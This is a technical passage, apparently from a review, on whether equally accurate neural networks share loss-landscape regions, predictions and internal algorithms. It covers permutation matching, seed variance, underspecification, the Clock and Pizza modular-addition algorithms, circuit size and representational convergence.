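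Success also depends on normalisation, the rescaling of neurons' signals inside the network. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which relies on averages measured over many inputs, with layer normalisation, which rescales each input's signals separately. *REPAIR* (2022) describes the problem with averaged networks as variance collapse, in which neurons' outputs vary less from one input to the next and become nearly constant in deep layers. This happens because the average of two signals with equal variance and a correlation of 0.4 has only 70% of that variance, and the reduction compounds from layer to layer. *REPAIR* restores the original statistics after averaging.

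Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, matched neurons by their responses to data instead of by their weights. This also removed the barrier in wide fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They then applied the reordering found after training to the two networks' initial random weights. The average of these untrained networks classified images of clothing significantly better than chance, so in a sense the networks had been in the same valley from the beginning. Ainsworth and colleagues had found no such connection early in training, but they had not used a reordering from the end of training.

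In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, however, a notable barrier usually remained after matching, even when the networks were wide. High learning rates made it larger. Benzing and colleagues concluded that these networks probably reach different valleys, though they could not rule out that a better reordering exists.

Transformers have further symmetries in their attention heads. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), Theus and colleagues (2025) were the first to demonstrate linear mode connectivity in transformers, using a broader class of symmetries that includes reordering.

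Kiss and colleagues also found that the line between two matched networks can contain slightly better networks than either end. They formed 50 pairs from 100 ResNet-20s, each 16 times the usual width. Moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its matched partner raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same distance in a random direction or towards an unmatched partner gave no gain. The improvement is small, about 18 of 10,000 test images, but it shows that the networks in a connected region are not all equally good.

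### Can width replace reordering?

Wider networks are usually thought to be easier to average because more neurons allow more orderings, one of which is likely to align the two networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) tested this by averaging very wide networks without reordering their neurons. For ResNet-20s of 32 times the usual width, CIFAR-10 accuracy at the midpoint fell by 2.7 percentage points without reordering and by 5.1 when weight matching was used to reorder the neurons. Results varied widely between pairs, so this is weak evidence that not reordering is better, but reordering clearly wasn't necessary. The 5.1-point drop also suggests that the zero barrier in *Git Re-Basin* depends on details of training.

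For example, suppose two networks with four hidden neurons each compute the same function, but one uses only neurons 1 and 2 and the other only neurons 3 and 4. Averaging their weights halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so each network contributes a quarter of its original output. If both output 6, the averaged network outputs 3. In general, averaging two networks with L layers gives (1/2)^L times the sum of their outputs, provided that each network's weights produce no output from the other's signals and that applying ReLU to the sum of their signals is almost the same as applying it to each and adding the results.

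This scaling doesn't change a classifier's top answer, but it makes the network less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues got a loss barrier near zero only after multiplying the outputs by a suitable constant. The effect disappeared when they weakened the weight decay, so it depends on how the networks were trained as well as on their width.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, returned to reordering, but looked for an order in which the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible, whereas weight matching lines up similar neurons. This reduced the need for very wide networks and let them merge a network trained on digits with one trained on clothing by adding the weights instead of averaging them.

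*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) examines when training would put the same feature on the same neuron in every run, which would make reordering unnecessary. Fixing some of each neuron's weights at different random values makes no two neurons formally interchangeable, but this may not be enough. A neuron that cannot use a certain pixel can often recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, and so compute nearly the same function as a neuron that can. Whether a function lands on the same neuron each time depends on how large the weights that aren't fixed must be. If the function needs much larger weights on one neuron than on another, training that favours small weights will tend to put it on the second neuron in every run.

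### Does a barrier mean that the networks learned different things?

A barrier between two networks with their neurons in the original order is weak evidence that the networks differ, since there can be a barrier even between a network and a reordered copy of itself. A barrier that remains after the neurons are matched is better evidence, but it can also result from a poor match, because there are far too many orderings to check.

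Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model start with their neurons in the same order, so neuron order is less likely to explain a barrier between them. Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuned language classifiers can still fall into clusters that generalise differently, and Ainsworth and colleagues cite this work as showing that linear connectivity can fail even after fine-tuning. In such cases, a barrier may well reflect a difference in what the models learned.

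Two networks can have no barrier between them and still have learned different things. Garipov's curves pass through networks that make different predictions, and the digit and clothing networks could share one set of weights although they had learned different tasks.

### Moving through the connected region

AutoNEB and Garipov's curve-finding method both start from two trained networks, so an engineer couldn't use them to reach a preferable network without already having it.

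Garipov and colleagues also devised a method that starts from a single network. It raises and lowers the learning rate every few passes through the data, so that the network repeatedly moves away and settles again nearby. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, two networks from this method gave different answers on 14.6% of test images, compared with 20.0% for two independently trained networks. Their accuracy was about 78.0%, compared with 78.5% for fully trained networks. The method can therefore find noticeably different networks with slightly lower accuracy, but it does not direct the search towards a desired property.

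Moving through connected minima toward a preferred solution requires a secondary criterion that changes gradually. In the two-weight network of the first section, a straight line with zero loss joins the solution that gradient descent finds, (0.4, 0.8), to the sparse solution (0, 1). The sum of absolute values falls steadily along this line, which is why penalizing it removes the unwanted weight. The number of nonzero weights stays at two until the last point, so it can't be used to choose a direction.

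## Do equally accurate networks make the same predictions?

Networks in one connected region of low loss can still make different predictions, so researchers measure these differences separately. For example, if four networks classify the same five photographs and make one mistake each, they are equally accurate but may get different photographs wrong.

| Photograph | Right answer | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
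|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| 5 | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog |

All four networks are 80% accurate. The simplest measure of how much their predictions differ is the disagreement rate, the share of examples on which two networks give different answers. It is zero for A and B and 40% for every other pair, so the average over the six pairs is 33%.

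*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures for a whole set of equally good models. Discrepancy is the largest disagreement between the model in use and any other model in the set. If A is in use, replacing it with C or D would change 40% of the answers. Companies that retrain their models call such changes churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn without a gain in accuracy can disrupt systems built around the old model. The other measure is ambiguity, which the first section introduced. It is 60% here because at least two networks differ on each of photographs 3, 4 and 5.

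The discrepancy is at most twice the error rate of the model in use, plus the tolerance, as with the two 90%-accurate classifiers in the first section. For A this limit is 40%, which C and D reach. Ambiguity can be much higher, because each additional network can be wrong on new examples. Marx and colleagues give a case in which four classifiers are each 75% accurate and any two differ on half of the data, but the ambiguity is 100%. Ambiguity is a worst-case measure, and it can exaggerate how arbitrary the predictions are. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that many distinct, equally good models may still make mostly the same predictions.

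These measures use only each network's top answer. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they count as disagreeing, though their outputs are almost equal. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, instead measure how much the networks' probabilities for a single input differ. For any weighting of the networks, they find the central prediction with the smallest weighted average distance to the networks' predictions. They then choose the weighting that makes this distance as large as possible, and convert the distance to a scale. The scale runs from 1, when all the networks give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when each class has a network that is certain of it. The pair above scores about 1.0002. A pair that gives "cat" 90% and 10% scores about 1.44, and a pair certain of opposite answers scores 2.

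### Separate runs on ordinary test data

In an influential early comparison, *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained three designs of image network on CIFAR-10, each several times from different random weights. The designs reached accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They also made variants of a single trained network, for example by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random neurons, or drawing new weights similar to those from the last steps of training. They divided each disagreement rate by the error rate, because less accurate networks have more room to disagree. At similar accuracy, independently trained networks disagreed more than the variants did, and the gap was larger on harder tasks and for stronger networks. Searching only around one trained network therefore misses much of the variety among equally accurate networks.

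A rule of thumb from later work is that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. The CIFAR-100 networks in the previous section fit this rule, with 20.0% disagreement and a 21.5% error rate.

Ambiguity is much higher in a large pool. In the pools of 100 networks that Apicella and colleagues trained, it reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, although each network was wrong on only about 14% of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the networks were about 93% accurate and ambiguity was mostly below 20%. Ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, so a fairly small number of networks accounted for most of the disagreement.

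In the same study, varying only the initial weights produced about as much disagreement on tabular data as varying all the random choices at once. On images, it mattered much less which random choices varied. An earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen helps explain this. They found that changing a single bit of the initial weights is enough to produce the full amount of disagreement between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) replicated this finding, though the result depended on the length of training.

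Training settings also affect how much networks disagree. In *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) stopped training all their networks at the same accuracy and found that predictions varied less between seeds when learning rates were low, and also when batches (the groups of examples used for each training step) were large.

### Are some seeds better than others?

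If networks from different seeds differ, an engineer might train many and keep the one with the best test score. To test whether this works, Jordan trained 60,000 nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best network beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the test images in half. Networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points above the mean, on average, on the other half, so most of their advantage was luck.

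The reason is that the networks' mistakes on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both images right, and 21.83% did. If mistakes were independent across all 10,000 images, the networks' scores would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan estimated from this small excess that accuracy on unlimited data of the same kind would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The estimate for networks trained on ImageNet was 0.034 points.

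Jordan's result is compatible with the evidence of Fort and colleagues because it concerns how many answers are right, not which ones. If a share p of the networks gets an image right, that image adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct answers, and two randomly chosen networks differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). A standard deviation of 0.145 points is 14.5 images, so the variance is about 210. In a typical pair, one network is right and the other wrong on about 420 of the 10,000 images. Each network is right on about half of these, so the two have nearly the same accuracy while computing noticeably different functions.

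Jordan's conclusion holds for networks trained to the end by a stable method. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, so some seeds did produce more accurate networks. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

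In a similar case in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed moved a benchmark score about twice as much as the sampling error of its 1,000 questions. Independent mistakes alone cannot spread the scores by more than the sampling error, so these models probably differed in quality.

### Data unlike the training data

Larger differences appear when the test data differ systematically from the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models disagreed on 6.9% of these sentences, but on at least 28%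 of them, some of the 100 models were right and others wrong.

They then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. This fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps of subject and object, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Performance was fairly consistent across networks on five of the six main categories of HANS, so the training data constrained some kinds of behaviour much more than others.

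*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) connects these results to the loss landscape. Juneja and colleagues found their clusters of fine-tuned classifiers among these same 100 models. Grouping the models by loss barriers gave almost the same result as grouping them by their scores on the shared-words part of HANS, so in this case, at least, models in different valleys computed different functions.

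In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They showed that this problem is widespread and warn that such models can behave very differently in use. Underspecification is different from a fault in the data that affects every good model. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so any network that predicts their diagnoses well would be expected to rely on the marks and to fail without them. When networks that differ only in their random seed fail to different degrees, the data do not determine whether a network will use the shortcut.

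They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. They tested them all on distorted images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between seeds in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
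|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On the ordinary images, the spread was no larger than random mistakes would produce, which agrees with Jordan's later result. It was larger on ObjectNet, so some seeds really were better there. D'Amour and colleagues also reported how often pairs of networks disagreed on ImageNet and ObjectNet. For the object categories that the two collections share, disagreement between ResNet-50s rose from 24.5% on ImageNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet, and between BiT networks from 9.4% to 25.3%. Heljakka and colleagues object that D'Amour and colleagues measured only variation in total accuracy, which hides differences in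 the kinds of mistakes, but these disagreement rates are an exception.

They found similar effects in models meant for practical use. Ten networks that detect eye disease differed only in the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, although there were only 287 such photographs. Another test measured how accurately 100 fine-tuned versions of BERT identified which person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the models differed in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

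Jordan later confirmed that accuracy varies more between networks on shifted data, using a method that removes the noise of a finite test set. Among 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan could not explain why the variation increases when the data shift.

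In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers fell into two groups when tested on problems of a new length. At many model sizes, some random seeds produced models that did well and others produced models that did badly, so the average score over seeds would not describe either group.

### Language models with different seeds

Text contains many rare words and unusual contexts, so language models can differ even on ordinary text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pre-training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent between seeds at each size, and training went through the same stages at about the same times. The only two outliers were runs of the largest size whose loss spiked suddenly.

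The models still chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two models pick the same option 62.5% of the time. These small models often lack the knowledge to answer correctly, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

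Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the same runs more closely. They used five seeds of each size and compared the probabilities that each model gave to every possible next token at 4,662 places in a text. The differences between seeds changed in four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models treat every token as almost equally likely, and the differences between them hardly change.
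- From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is. This is the same for every seed, so they quickly become more alike.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they begin to use the preceding words, and quickly grow apart.
- From step 2,000 to the end, at step 143,000, they slowly become more alike again. This phase begins at about the time that they get better at using long contexts.

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were growing apart. They were all getting closer to the true probabilities, but in different ways.

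In the last phase, larger models became similar faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models' predictions became similar for frequent words and function words such as "the", but less so for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on a grammar test. They also found the last two phases in a set of BERT models, for which no early checkpoints were available.

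### Does scale shrink the differences?

Larger networks probably agree more often on ordinary data, at least where they are more accurate, because two networks can't disagree on examples that both get right. BiT networks disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 16.0% for ResNet-50s. This comparison overstates the effect of scale because the BiT networks were all fine-tuned from one pre-trained model. The work on language models is better evidence because it compares separate pre-training runs, but it only covers models with up to 410 million weights.

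Results from somewhat larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even with the order of the data fixed, but scores on one benchmark, HellaSwag, and the loss on Wikipedia text were relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights had nearly the same average score (54.0, 54.3 and 54.5), but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

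Networks with nearly equal loss can still make different predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across random seeds. Yet combining the predictions of several of these models lowered the loss, which wouldn't have happened if their predictions had been identical.

Different language models also seem to be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement between pairs of models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models. Human readers scored 0.040 with one another on the same scale. But the newer models also tended to be more capable, so the study could not separate the effect of scale from other changes. It also doesn't show how much models trained with the same recipe would vary between seeds.

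Scale seems less likely to remove the differences on shifted data. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast, but its accuracy there varied more between seeds (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50). ResNet-50 got only 9.1% of these images right, so its accuracy had little room to vary. The choice of seed can therefore matter more for a better model on inputs where weaker models all fail.

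Among fully trained networks, picking the seed with the best ordinary test score gains almost nothing, but selecting for behaviour on rare or shifted inputs can help a lot. McCoy and colleagues' best model on subject-object swaps was only as good as the others on ordinary sentences, so ordinary test scores would not have identified it. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on ordinary and distorted images. An engineer therefore needs examples of the unusual inputs, or a training method that favours the wanted behaviour on them.

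## Do equally accurate networks compute in the same way?

Two networks can make identical predictions but compute them differently, as (2, 0) and (0, 1) did in the two-weight example. Researchers often look for such differences on tasks small enough that a trained network can get every possible input right. Networks that do this all give the same answers, so they can differ only in how they compute them.

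The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero on reaching a number p. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Such a network first turns each number into a learned list of coordinates, called its embedding. After training, the embeddings usually lay on circles, with each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and the whole number k sets the order of the numbers around the circle. On a clock face, p is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30° further round than the last. A trained network typically has several circles with different values of k.

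The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier network, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer owns a pair of opposite slices, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the answer. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, and this distance carries over into the score:

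|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

On the clock face, 10 + 3 is 1, and the numbers 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°. The Clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. It gives the answer 1 a score of 1, and the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 a score of 0.87 each. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), which is about (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle also gives 30°, but the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the scores shrink to 0.26 and 0.22.

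The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles largely solves this, because different pairs are opposite on each. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

The Clock has to multiply its inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much information to take from each position in the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a ReLU layer can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues therefore compared transformers with standard attention to transformers whose attention they held constant.

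*The Clock and the Pizza* uses two tests to identify the Pizza algorithm. If a network uses the Pizza, the score of the right answer should depend on the distance between a and b. The first test therefore measures how much the scores vary among pairs with the same distance, relative to their overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with standard attention. The Pizza should also respond in the same way to small changes in either embedding, which the second test measures. This symmetry was 99% with constant attention and 33% with standard attention. When attention strength and network width were varied, the preferred algorithm switched sharply. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used no circle. The paper concludes that the same training data can lead to qualitatively different algorithms.

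### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute this. They studied all the neurons that share a circle as one group. Before the ReLU, a first-layer neuron in these networks receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that training sets for each neuron. If the two shifts are equal, this can be rewritten as

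(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The whole group then depends on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all inputs they fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the group keeps all four original coordinates, which form a torus (the surface of a ring). The Clock's point at angle w(a + b) doesn't appear in either case.

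The shifts nearly matched in hundreds of trained networks, whichever of the two kinds of attention they used. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus instead. They count the torus as part of the same family because flattening it gives the disc.

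Their result is strong evidence that the Clock doesn't describe the first layer. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain, but they are weaker evidence of separate algorithms if both networks begin with the same disc.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a more abstract common algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. Although 59 is prime and can't be factored this way, each circle still narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on that circle.

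For example, the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. On the first circle, the number 7 above the right answer sits next to it, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. Leaving out the Pizza's distance factor, this wrong answer scores 0.99 on that circle, against 1 for the right answer. It scores −0.62 and 0.19 on the other two, so its total is 0.56, while the right answer's is 3. McCracken and colleagues showed that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. They found this logarithmic growth in transformers with both kinds of attention, and in networks without attention that had either trained embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Networks with one hidden layer and no attention or trained embeddings used about p/2 circles, which is all of them. They regard Clock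 and Pizza as two ways of carrying out this one procedure.

Whether networks with standard and constant attention compute in the same way therefore depends on the level of description.

| What one compares | Do the two kinds of network differ? |
|---|---|
| Individual weights | Yes, as any two training runs do |
| How the scores depend on the distance between a and b | Yes (Zhong and colleagues) |
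| The shape formed by first-layer neurons that share a circle | Hardly (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
| How the circles together single out an answer | No (McCracken and colleagues) |
| The answers | No, if both are always right |

Even perfectly accurate networks, which all match at a coarse enough level of description, differ at a fine enough one. The useful level depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network would get wrong needs the second row, but a teacher explaining the method to a student could use the fourth.

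### Circuits of different sizes

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured exactly how many components carry the information that a task depends on. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running state, to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Each network kept its state in six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

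To find the units that carry this information, He and colleagues used an interchange intervention. Suppose the network receives 101 in one run and 100 in another, the donor run. They copy the donor's values for a chosen set of units into the first run, then continue that run with 010. Without the copying, the network receives 101010, which contains three ones, and outputs "odd". If the copied units carry the information, it instead outputs "even", as it would for 100010. They repeated this for all 512 combinations of three-digit strings. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set for which the intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time.

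The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. Someone who wanted a small circuit could train several of these networks and keep one with a two-unit circuit, without losing accuracy. With six units per network, there are only 63 sets to test.

He and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and five models of the same architecture that other developers had trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers swapped in attention head outputs from a donor sentence, which repeated the other name.

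| Model | Accuracy | Success with the best two heads | Heads needed for 90% success | Heads needed for 95% success | Layers of the smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
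| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

The five models that differ only in seed look alike at the 90% threshold but not at 95%. The difference is modest, since the best pair of heads succeeds about 91% of the time in two models and 96% to 98% in the others. In one model, the number of heads needed to reach 95% rose from two to three and fell back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. The heads are also in similar positions, with four of the five models using one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. The head numbers differ between models, but heads within a layer are interchangeable. GPT-2 small differs more clearly, but its training differed in more than the seed.

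Larger models can differ too. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion weights needed two heads for this, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

Circuit size measures only how widely a network spreads a piece of information, so a network with four units in its circuit may compute that information in the same way as one with two.

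### The same picture from orderly and disorderly networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report much larger internal differences in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They started from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm produced new ones by varying the networks behind them.

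One of these networks produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, until its picture looked identical to the first. A picture shows a network's output for every pixel, so the two networks computed practically the same function. Each neuron's response across all the pixels also forms a picture, which makes the internal steps visible.

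In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patchworks, and the symmetry emerged only at the output. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink in the evolved network, but it distorted the picture in the trained one. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one idea into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes ideas that should be separate.

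Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they used principal components to look at combinations of neurons, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the network may have orderly features spread over combinations of neurons. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures.

The evidence is mostly visual and the networks are tiny, but it shows that in each case an orderly solution existed and ordinary training from random weights reached a disorderly one. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that this happened because Picbreeder favoured networks in which small changes produced variations that people found interesting, whereas gradient descent shapes a network only to fit the target.

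Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found in *Are UFOs Real?* that a penalty can make gradient descent produce more orderly representations. They trained a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the responses of the main network's neurons. The penalty is the reconstruction error, which is lower for regular patterns. They first rescaled each neuron's responses to a fixed variance, so the main network couldn't reduce the penalty by shrinking the responses. With this penalty, a network drew nearly the same butterfly as without it, but from visibly more regular parts.

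The penalty was also tested on division modulo 97, where a small transformer typically memorises the training examples long before it can solve new ones. With the penalty and weight decay together, the median network reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. The internal order of a network can thus affect how quickly it learns to generalise.

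### Do representations converge as models grow?

Large models might differ less than these small ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They suggested that the models are all approaching a shared representation of the statistical structure of the world. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh's team tested this by measuring whether different models place the same items close together.

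Such a measure can be local or global. A local measure lists each item's nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many appear in both lists. For example, if the three nearest neighbours of a cat photograph are a kitten, a tiger and a dog in one model and a kitten, a dog and a sofa in the other, the overlap is two thirds. A global measure compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other.

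*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on such measures without being more alike. One reason is that researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items in one model and recalculated the score, then counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data gave. The global convergence then largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but not similar distances to them.

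Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing, because it may come from chance correlations, which multiply as models grow.

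Local agreement is therefore the best-supported part of the hypothesis. But two networks that match perfectly on all these measures could still work differently inside. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and another to cars. Rotating their activations by 45° gives two neurons that each respond to a mixture of both, but leaves every distance between items unchanged. The two versions would score as identical on these measures, although one is much easier to interpret.

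### Many explanations of one network

A single network can have many valid explanations. Two analysts could therefore study identical copies of a network, report different circuits, and wrongly conclude that the copies compute differently.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with a network that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons. They deleted parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a simple logical operation. Different sets of operations can compute XOR, as in the two small networks described earlier, and each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average.

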